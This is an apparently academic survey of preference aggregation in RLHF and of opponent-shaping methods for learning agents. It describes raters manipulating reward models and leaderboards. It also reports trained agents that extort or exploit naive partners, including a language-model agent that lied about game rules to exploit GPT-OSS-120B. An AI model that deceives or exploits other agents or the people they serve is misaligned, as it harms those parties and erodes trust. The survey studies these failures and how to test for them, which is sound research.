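The theorem does not apply to the median here because preferences about caution are *single-peaked*, meaning that each rater has an ideal setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. The theorem assumes that raters may rank the settings in any order, but nobody ranks 2 first, 16 second and 3 last.

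Preferences over several features are harder to combine, even if each feature is simple. Suppose an assistant can become either warmer or more detailed, but not both. Three raters give warmth and detail the weights (3, 2), (5, 6) and (2, 4). The median weights are 3 for warmth and 4 for detail, so the assistant becomes more detailed, as two of the three raters want. If the first rater claims a weight of 10 for warmth, the median for warmth rises to 5 and the assistant becomes warmer, which the first rater prefers. If the assistant could improve both, it would do so whether or not the first rater lied, and the rater would gain nothing by lying.

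### A median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that each combination of feature levels within fixed limits is achieved by some policy, so raising one feature never requires lowering another. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows.

1. For each rater separately, find the weights that best explain that rater's comparisons. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
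2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater answered with. More comparisons make it smaller.
3. Take one point from each rater's region and find the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every combination of points to get the set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

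If the weights were known exactly, honesty would always be a best response. The best policy would raise every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lower every feature with a negative one. A rater who agrees with a feature's direction has no reason to lie about it, and one who disagrees can't reverse it because their honest weight is already on the other side of zero from the median.

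With a limited number of comparisons, estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, so the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i gains at most

C κ_i √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

by lying, where C is a constant and κ_i is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the range of possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit.

If all raters are honest, the group's loss compared with the best policy is at most

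C √(d log(k/δ)/k) + C k κ* √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the rater whose data cover it worst. The same bound holds if raters lie only in ways that are at least as good for them as honesty whatever the others do.

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and the second comes from estimation error. Doubling the number of raters reduces the first term but doubles the second. To keep the second term from growing, the company would need about four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total. The theorem also requires a separate estimate for each rater, and few people provide enough ratings for that.

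### Voting on one question at a time

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) settle each question with a separate vote instead of using medians of weights. Every vote is between two answers, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. Raters state only which answer they prefer, so they can't exaggerate, and voting against their own preference can only hurt them on that question.

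They also show that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof if raters never make mistakes and the assistant gets the same mix of questions as in training. The fitted model then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice.

Companies usually train the assistant further towards the highest-scoring answers, so raters can benefit from lying. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the share of comparisons each would win against a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose three raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. If an answer gets one point for each answer it beats on each rater's list, A gets 13 points and B gets 12. If one of B's supporters falsely says that C and D are better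 than A, A falls to 11 and B wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites this incentive to misreport as a reason to treat data collection as a problem of designing rules.

The choice of answers to compare can change the winner even when every rater is honest. If three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins. Suppose B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, is added, so that the first three raters rank the answers A, B, B′ and the other two rank them B, B′, A. If each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, B now wins by 7 points to 6. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the engineers must still decide which answers count as similar.

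Reward models can also fail in a more basic way, by scoring an answer that every rater prefers below the alternative. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen when the model has a limited set of features. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others can outweigh fitting this one.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

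Comparisons show which answer people prefer but reveal little about how much they care. Suppose 40 people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 60 others value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The total value is 40 for A and 6 for B. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, B wins 60% of comparisons, and a model that follows the majority delivers 15% of the possible welfare.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's *distortion* as the ratio between the best possible average welfare and the average welfare the method achieves, and they study the worst case. They assume people choose with some randomness, so that someone who values one answer more than another by an amount u picks it with probability σ(βu). In the example, if β is 10, the 60 people with a weak preference often choose A by chance, and A wins about 56% of comparisons. If β is 50,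 they rarely do, and A wins only 40%. Some inconsistency in people's choices therefore helps reveal how much they care.

When each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2. For large β, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β, even without the penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a limit on how far the policy can move, it can grow exponentially in β.

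An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does achieve β/2. It treats training as a zero-sum game between two policies, where each wins by producing the answer people prefer, and looks for a minimax strategy instead of scoring each answer. This also works when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the policy can mix the three answers. The method is not strategyproof for unrestricted preferences, since it is neither a mixture of dictatorships nor limited to two fixed options.

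Asking each rater more questions can recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person isn't enough to tell whether a population is indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

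### Whose preferences count

A method that resists exaggeration may also ignore people who really feel strongly. Suppose 40% of an assistant's users need accessibility details in travel advice and give those details a weight of +3, while 60% prefer shorter answers and give the details a weight of −1. The average weight is +0.6, which would keep the details, but the median is −1, which would remove them. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not bring the median closer to the average, so the guarantee that welfare approaches its best possible level does not cover this case. Using the average serves this minority better, but it also lets people sway the result by pretending to need something.

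Wojtowicz and colleagues propose protecting minorities by maximising total welfare while keeping every person above a chosen minimum. This amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested the method on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model answers. Both RLHF and the strategyproof alternative left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a higher minimum lowered it further. They do not prove that the method is strategyproof, and people could try to get extra weight by overstating the harm they suffer.

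Many people never get to rate. In the caution example, if the raters with ideals of 2 and 3 can't take part because the rating site isn't in their language, the median rises from 4 to 5 without anyone lying. When a company pools all its ratings, a group that supplies 80% of them on every topic gets 80% of the influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about contractors who do not represent the public. A company can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but not to groups with no raters.

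Even a representative set of raters can produce a biased model, depending on who rates what. Suppose Alice tends to call health answers unsafe and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe. Someone who wants a cautious model can give Alice the health answers and Bob the political ones, and someone who wants a permissive model can do the reverse. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested this in *Feedback Gerrymandering* with recorded ratings, using each person's past ratings to decide which new items to assign them. They kept the number of ratings per person and per item the same, and in the chatbot data they also kept the gender balance of each item's raters the same.

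In one test on chatbot safety, the share of answers the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%. On another split of the same data, it rose only from 0% to 5%, and in a larger test the direction of the effect depended on which ordinary assignments served as the comparison. Results were steadier for hazard ratings of road videos, where the choice of assignments could move the model's scores about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale. Fixing half of the assignments by a public rule that ignored past ratings cut the gap between the raised and lowered scores from 7.0 points to 2.8.

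Organised groups can also shift a median by adding raters. In the caution example, two extra accounts that each report 16 raise the median from 4 to 5. Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers add context to posts, guards against this by publishing a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that coordinated groups can fake such agreement, and its estimates of the effort involved led X to add safeguards. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), 5–20% of raters acting in bad faith were enough to defeat the system, depending on how polarised the other raters were.

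### Do people rate strategically?

The best behavioural evidence comes from music recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment in which 750 people used a custom music player. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations afterwards. In a survey, nearly half said they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms, for example by ignoring songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

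These people wanted better recommendations for themselves, not to change a model that everyone uses. Community Notes is closer to the case of changing a shared model, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that its contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with. This shows that they choose selectively what to rate, not that they lie, since their ratings may still be sincere.

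Other studies show what manipulation could achieve. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in the laboratory that feedback from one ordinary user could change what a small language model states as fact. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare language models. A high ranking is valuable to AI companies, but the site's operators said at the time that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the votes. None of these studies shows paid raters lying to steer a commercial assistant. The threat is plausible, especially where ratings are open to the public, but its size is unknown.

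### What an operator could measure

An operator who trains a model on ratings could find out more with a few checks.

- **Influence of each rater.** Retrain without one rater or group and see how much the model changes. In the caution example, leaving out the rater who reported 16 lowers the average from 6 to 3.5, but the median only from 4 to 3.5.
- **Response to incentives.** Tell a random half of raters that their ratings will train the model and the other half that they will not, and make both statements true. If the two halves rate the same answers differently, some raters are adapting to how their ratings are used.
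- **Effect of assignments.** Record who rated what and who chose the assignments, then compare the model with one trained on randomly assigned ratings. Liu and colleagues found that random assignments can themselves produce quite different models, so the comparison needs several.
- **Missing raters.** Compare the people who rate with the people who use the model or feel its effects, separately for each topic.
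- **Quality of ratings.** *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to those who often prefer the weaker one.

The last check detects careless raters more reliably than strategic ones, who can rate the easy pairs correctly and lie only about the topics they care about. Removing raters for unusual answers is riskier, because someone with an honest minority view can give the same answers as someone who is exaggerating.

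It may be better to give raters a reason to be honest. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) does this with payments, although Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. *Towards a Theory of Strategic Alignment* (Wu, 2025) describes a payment-free method for academic conferences. Authors rank their own papers, and the conference adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit the rankings. Under certain conditions, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to rank honestly, and no other equilibrium is better for the authors. In simulations, the method corrected about 10% of mistaken rejections. ICML, a large machine learning conference, was running pilot experiments with it in 2025.

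## Training an agent among other agents that are learning

An agent that plays repeatedly against another learner can influence what it learns, because the agent's moves are part of the other's data. A rater can sway a model in the same way. *Opponent shaping* means training an agent to account for how its actions change what other agents learn. Researchers developed it because agents that learn independently tend to defect in social dilemmas, even when the game repeats and cooperation could leave them better off.

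### When cooperation pays in a repeated game

With the payoffs used earlier, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gets −2 in each round, plus 2 if its partner cooperates and minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each agent −2 + 2 − 1 = −1. Cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 1 in the current round, so it can raise the agent's total payoff only by making the partner more likely to cooperate later.

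Suppose the partner reacts only to the agent's last move. It cooperates with probability p if the agent has just cooperated, and with probability q if the agent has just defected. Cooperating now raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by p − q, and the partner's cooperation is worth 2. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating therefore pays if

2γ(p − q) ≥ 1.

A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. For this strategy p = 1 and q = 0, so the condition becomes γ ≥ ½. When this holds, an agent facing tit-for-tat cannot do better than cooperate throughout, so two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. The threshold is the same as for players who punish one defection forever, but tit-for-tat lets a defector restore cooperation by accepting one bad round. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident,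 though, they take turns defecting and average −1.5 each until another mistake breaks the pattern.

Independent learners rarely learn tit-for-tat, because their partners hardly react to them at first. Let p be the probability that a partner cooperates after the learner cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates after the learner defects. If the discount factor γ is 0.96, cooperating is better for the learner only when p exceeds q by at least 0.52. If p and q are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, only about 11% of partners meet this condition. Most learners therefore defect more and more, whatever their partner did last. This brings their own p and q closer together, which gives their partners even less reason to cooperate.

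*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of such learners 50 times, with γ at 0.96 and policies based only on the previous round. The learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Before training, the models showed some cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but reinforcement learning removed it.

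### The LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule called LOLA, after the title of their paper. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected discounted payoffs. A *naive learner* treats the other agent's policy as fixed and changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)), where Δθ₂(θ₁) = η∇θ₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

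The symbol ∇θ₂ means the slope with respect to θ₂, so Δθ₂ is the next step that agent 2 would take as a naive learner with step size η. This step depends on θ₁ because agent 2 learns from playing against agent 1. For small steps, the value is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇θ₂V₁. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁, treating ∇θ₂V₁ as constant, and obtain

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇θ₁V₁ + δη(∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂,

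where δ is agent 1's own step size. The update has these parts:

- ∇θ₁V₁ is the naive learner's direction, which improves agent 1's payoff against agent 2 as it is now.
- ∇θ₂V₁ is how much agent 1 would gain or lose if agent 2's policy changed.
- ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ is how a change in agent 1's policy would alter what agent 2 learns next.

Multiplying the last two gives a shaping term, which favours changes that lead agent 2 to learn something useful to agent 1.

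Suppose agent 2 cooperates half the time whatever happens. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p after agent 2 cooperates and q after it defects, with p and q both starting at ½. Let γ be 0.96 and η be 0.5, and measure payoffs as a discounted average per round. Agent 1's payoff rises by 2 per unit increase in agent 2's probability of cooperating. Raising p makes cooperation more attractive to agent 2 at a rate of 2γ = 1.92, and raising q makes it less attractive at the same rate. The shaping term is therefore 0.5 × 2 × 1.92 = 1.92 for p and −1.92 for q.

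| Push on agent 1's policy | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Shaping term | +1.92 | −1.92 |
| Total | +1.44 | −2.40 |

A naive learner would cooperate less in both cases. The LOLA agent learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, as in tit-for-tat. If η were below 1/8, the shaping term would be too weak to keep p from falling.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, LOLA agents that could calculate the slopes exactly matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, while naive learners matched it 21% of the time. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA agents matched tit-for-tat 66% of the time and averaged −1.17 per round. Unlike naive learners, LOLA agents also settled at the equilibrium of matching pennies.

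Foerster and colleagues then tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took every coin they could reach, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when each LOLA agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves.

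### What COLA and POLA changed

LOLA treats the other agent as a naive learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the Tandem game. Two players choose numbers x and y. Each loses (x + y)², but the first gets back 2x and the second gets back 2y. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with a combined loss of 0. Two LOLA agents that use a look-ahead step of 0.1 and no small-step approximation settle where x + y is about 1.31, with a combined loss of 0.82. Each raises its own number because it expects the other to respond by lowering its number.

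One possible fix is for each agent to assume that the other uses LOLA, then that the other assumes this too, and so on. In the Tandem game with a step size of 1, the proposed changes roughly double at each level and never settle. COLA avoids this regress by training two neural networks to produce the agents' updates, f₁ and f₂. With L₁ and L₂ as the agents' losses and α as the step size, the networks learn to satisfy

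f₁ = −α∇θ₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α∇θ₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Each agent's update then anticipates the update that the other really makes.

Willi and colleagues tested COLA on a version of the ultimatum game in which one player proposes to split $10 either equally or $8 to $2, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. COLA was the only method they tested that consistently reached the equal split at a high look-ahead rate, while every method reached the unequal split at a low rate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents with a high look-ahead rate got close to the best total payoff, using a noisier form of tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also prove that agents with consistent expectations can still overshoot in the Tandem game, so LOLA's mistaken belief about its opponent is not the whole cause of overshooting.

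LOLA's results also depend on how a program stores its policy. In the earlier example with η = 0.05, the total push on p is −0.29, so agent 1 learns to cooperate less. Suppose agent 2's program instead stores half of its probability of cooperating, rather than the probability itself. It behaves as before, but each learning step moves the probability four times as far. The push on p becomes +0.29, so agent 1 learns to reward cooperation.

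Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that this matters in practice. LOLA learned tit-for-tat when the program stored a separate number for each situation. It failed completely after a change of coordinates that left every policy available, and it often failed with neural networks. Their method, POLA, chooses the new policy that minimises

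agent 1's loss after agent 2 responds + β × the change in agent 1's action probabilities.

POLA models agent 2's response in the same way. The formula depends only on behaviour, so how a program stores its policy makes no difference. Finding the exact minimum is usually impractical, so POLA approximates it with repeated small steps, which often take many simulated games.

Zhao and colleagues tested POLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using neural networks whose moves could depend on the whole history of the game. POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a partner that always defected. They did about as well when they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves. LOLA agents in the same test often learned to always defect. Neither POLA nor COLA corrects both faults, because POLA makes a wrong assumption about an opponent that also uses POLA,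 and COLA's updates depend on how the policy is stored.

POLA is also slow. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) replaced the calculation of the opponent's learning step with the simpler assumption that the opponent chooses actions more often when it expects higher payoffs from them. An agent can influence those payoffs through its own later moves. LOQA took 2 hours to train on the Coin Game, compared with 8 for POLA.

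### How shaping becomes extortion

An agent that can steer another towards cooperation can also steer it into an unfair deal. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together, which averaged −1.99 each, but the LOLA agent gained more.

*Extortion* in the repeated prisoner's dilemma means playing so that the partner's best response is to cooperate while the extortioner keeps most of the benefit. William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such strategies in 2012. With the payoffs used here, one of them cooperates with

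- probability 0.8 after both players cooperated;
- probability 0.3 after it cooperated and the partner defected;
- probability 0.5 after it defected and the partner cooperated;
- probability 0 after both defected.

In a long game, the extortioner's average gain over mutual defection is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does. The partner does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates about 71% of the time and averages −0.71, while the partner averages −1.57. This is still better for the partner than the −2 from mutual defection, so a learner that only follows its own payoff will accept these terms.

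*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that agents trained with M-FOS, a shaping method from 2022, learned strategies of this kind without anyone programming them in. M-FOS treats each whole game as one move in a longer game, during which the opponent learns. The agent can therefore plan over many of the opponent's learning steps, whereas LOLA looks only one step ahead.

### ShapeLLM: steering a language model that is still learning

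*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this longer view to language models, using two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model. In the baseline, both copies were naive learners that updated after every 20-round game. In the shaping experiments, one copy was a shaper that updated only after five games, to maximise its total payoff over all of them. The shaper's prompt included a running count of each outcome, but it had no access to the other model's parameters.

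The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In Chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, and both do badly if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can get a smaller, certain payoff by hunting a hare alone.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
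| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoff altered | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner earned well below 1, the payoff for mutual defection. This is worse for the learner than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, where cooperating is still in the partner's interest. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep the naive learner cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. The naive learner could have secured at least 1 by always defecting, but its training did not lead it back to that strategy.

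Shaping helped both players in Stag Hunt, where their interests coincide. In the prisoner's dilemma, it produced mutual cooperation only after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The method was the same with the original and changed payoffs, and the shaper's objective determined whether the other model gained or lost.

Shapers also succeeded against models that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, so the exploitation did not depend on an unusually trusting opponent. But all the experiments used one small model that answered with a single word, so they do not show how a larger model that can negotiate, or notice a pattern of exploitation, would respond.

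### Advantage Alignment: reciprocity in negotiation

LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOQA. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

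A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k)A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k < t,

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping.

The sum is positive if agent 1 has recently done better than usual, and the formula then favours actions that also help agent 2. If agent 1 has recently done worse, the formula favours actions that hurt agent 2. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action leaves agent 1 worse off by 0.5 but agent 2 better off by 2. If agent 1's advantage in the only earlier round was 1, the total is −0.5 + 1.62 = 1.12, so training makes the action more likely. If the earlier advantage was −1, the total is −2.12, and training makes the action less likely.

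Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters so that the model could not simply recall the game. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, in which they can lie, and then both submit a proposal. They get the best joint result by telling the truth and giving the coins to whoever values them more.

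They compared the method with two forms of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding each agent for its own payoff produced greedy agents, while rewarding each for the sum of both payoffs produced unconditional cooperators. The table shows average payoffs in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
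| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Cooperators do best with each other and worst against a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the joint gain to protect themselves against greedy partners, but they also take somewhat more than half when paired with a cooperator. The difference is larger in Split No-Comm, where the Advantage Alignment agent gets 134 and the cooperator gets 103. Reciprocal agents of this kind can therefore harm a partner that never retaliates.

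A further experiment tested the agents against an opponent trained specifically to beat them. In Trust-and-Split, a new Qwen agent rewarded only for its own payoff learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, sometimes by misstating which hand wins (for example, claiming that scissors beat rock). GPT-OSS-120B is a 2025 model and ran with low reasoning effort, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. When trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent instead, the new agent could not gain by acting greedily and learned to cooperate.

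The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's answers became malformed. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) excluded the original small-network versions of LOQA and Advantage Alignment from a tournament because neither passed their reproduction checks.

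### Cooperation through in-context inference

LOLA, ShapeLLM and Advantage Alignment all build shaping into training. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that training with varied partners may make this unnecessary. Their agents learn *in context*, meaning they adapt to what has happened so far in a game without changing their parameters. Language models can also do this, but the agents in these experiments were small recurrent networks.

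Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a simple program with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it faced. Weis and colleagues used two training methods, the standard A2C and a new one that learns to predict the whole game and favours moves with better predicted results. Agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

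They explain this result as a chain of causes, and tested each step.

1. **Varied partners lead to adaptation.** An agent trained only against the random programs learned to work out each one's strategy during a game and settle on a best response.
2. **Adaptation makes an agent open to extortion.** Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation the frozen agent's best response while taking more of the payoff.
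3. **Mutual extortion leads to cooperation.** They then trained two extortioners against each other. During each game, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and training reinforced the change.
4. **Mixed training combines these effects.** The random programs keep the agents adaptive, so other learners can keep shaping them.

The third step depends on both agents continuing to adapt. Two fixed extortioners of the kind described earlier would end up defecting against each other, because each one's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

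Two control experiments support the explanation. When Weis and colleagues told agents at the start of each game who their partner was, the agents no longer had to infer it, and they ended up defecting. Agents also ended up defecting when the random programs were removed. For the prediction-based method, however, the second control also removed those programs from the initial training data, so it changed two things at once.

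The third step has the weakest support. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, and the experiments cover only one game with two players. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. But variety alone did not produce cooperation in the experiments by Piche and colleagues. Without the shaping term, their language models still became greedy when they played against a store of their own past versions. Past versions of one agent may be too similar to each other to have the effect that random programs had.

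### One agent, two kinds of treatment

A shaping agent may cooperate with copies of itself and exploit everyone else. Lee and colleagues show this with DUOS, a program that learns its own learning rule. They trained the rule to maximise the agent's long-run payoff over many simulated lifetimes, in which the agent played with copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies. After training, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent sees.

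In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. Two copies of DUOS reached mutual cooperation in more than 99% of rounds. To check that DUOS was shaping the naive learner, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation came from the way DUOS changed its own behaviour during play.

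A developer who tested DUOS only against itself would see it cooperate almost perfectly. The agents it exploits may belong to people with fewer resources, whose software learns in a simple way or never retaliates.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method aimed at the beneficial use. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each possible action, and it estimates the partner's payoff as the payoff it would expect in the partner's place. It adds this estimate to its own payoff when it cooperates and subtracts it when it punishes. Standard learners learned to cooperate with a frozen agent of this kind when they would otherwise have defected. The estimate makes sense only if both players face the same kind of game, and Morri and colleagues designed the method for two players. With more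 players, punishing one defector may also hurt agents that cooperated.

### Choosing a method and testing the result

In practice, these methods differ mainly in what information they require about the other agent. A company that trains both agents in a simulation can use their parameters and payoffs freely, but when its agent meets another company's, it usually cannot see the other agent's parameters or payoffs.

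| Method | What it needs from the other agent | How it can fail | Partner to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Payoffs and policy parameters, or a policy inferred from moves | Overshoots against other shapers; depends on how policies are stored | Another LOLA agent |
| COLA | Payoffs and parameters | Can still overshoot; tested only on small games | An agent with a different learning rule |
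| POLA | As for LOLA, plus many simulated games | Slow; wrong about opponents that also use POLA | A POLA agent from a separate training run |
| ShapeLLM | Moves, seen over several of the other agent's updates | Exploits learners unless its own payoff favours cooperation | A naive learner |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards during training, but not afterwards | Some runs turn greedy; settings may not suit another model | A greedy agent, for every trained version |
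| Mixed training with varied partners | Moves only | Can return to defection; needs enough variety | Strategies absent from training |
| DUOS | Simulated partners during training, then moves only | Exploits naive learners | A naive learner |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | Moves, in a game that is similar for both | Not designed for more than two players | A partner with different payoffs |

If a developer controls training and knows both sides' rewards, Advantage Alignment has the best evidence so far for language models, provided the developer discards the runs in which agents turn greedy. If the rewards are unavailable, mixed training is the simplest option to try, but it has not yet been tested on language models. ShapeLLM is more useful for finding out whether a model can be exploited than for making it cooperative.

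Evidence on larger groups is thin. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the Advantage Alignment formula that sums the advantages of all the other agents. But *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a method based on reputation and gossip did better than LOLA and another shaping method in a ten-agent donation game. An agent in a large group may rarely meet the same partner twice, which leaves it little chance to shape what that partner learns.

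Whatever the method, the developer should freeze the trained agent and test it with partners that played no part in its training:

- **Fixed strategies**, including always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. Always cooperating is the easiest to leave out, and it reveals whether the agent takes advantage of a partner that never retaliates.
- **A new learner trained against the frozen agent.** If the learner finds a way to exploit the agent, others may too. Lee and colleagues added such exploiters to DUOS's training, which cut the most that an opponent could gain from it in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144.
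- **Agents from separate training runs**, since an agent may cooperate only with close copies of itself.
- **A partner that occasionally makes mistakes**, to see whether cooperation recovers.

If the agent will keep learning after deployment, a second set of tests should let it keep learning too. Freezing DUOS removed most of its influence over the naive learner, so testing only the frozen agent would have missed the exploitation.

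The results should give both players' payoffs, not just which player scored higher. DUOS had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma tournament although it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. The partner's payoff also needs a baseline, such as what it could secure by always defecting. LOLA's naive partner earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, while ShapeLLM's partner earned far less. Where the game affects outsiders, the results should include those effects too, because sellers that learn to keep prices high are cooperating with each other at buyers' expense.

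## Judging how agents divide the gains

Agents that cooperate can still divide the gains very unequally, as extortion in repeated games shows. To judge a division, an assessor needs a *welfare function*, a formula that combines the parties' payoffs into one score for the group. Different welfare functions can rank the same two agreements in opposite orders.

### Four measures of a division

Suppose two assistants negotiate for their principals and can reach either of two agreements. One is worth 10 to the first principal and 2 to the second. The other is worth 6 and 5.

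| Measure | (10, 2) | (6, 5) | Better agreement |
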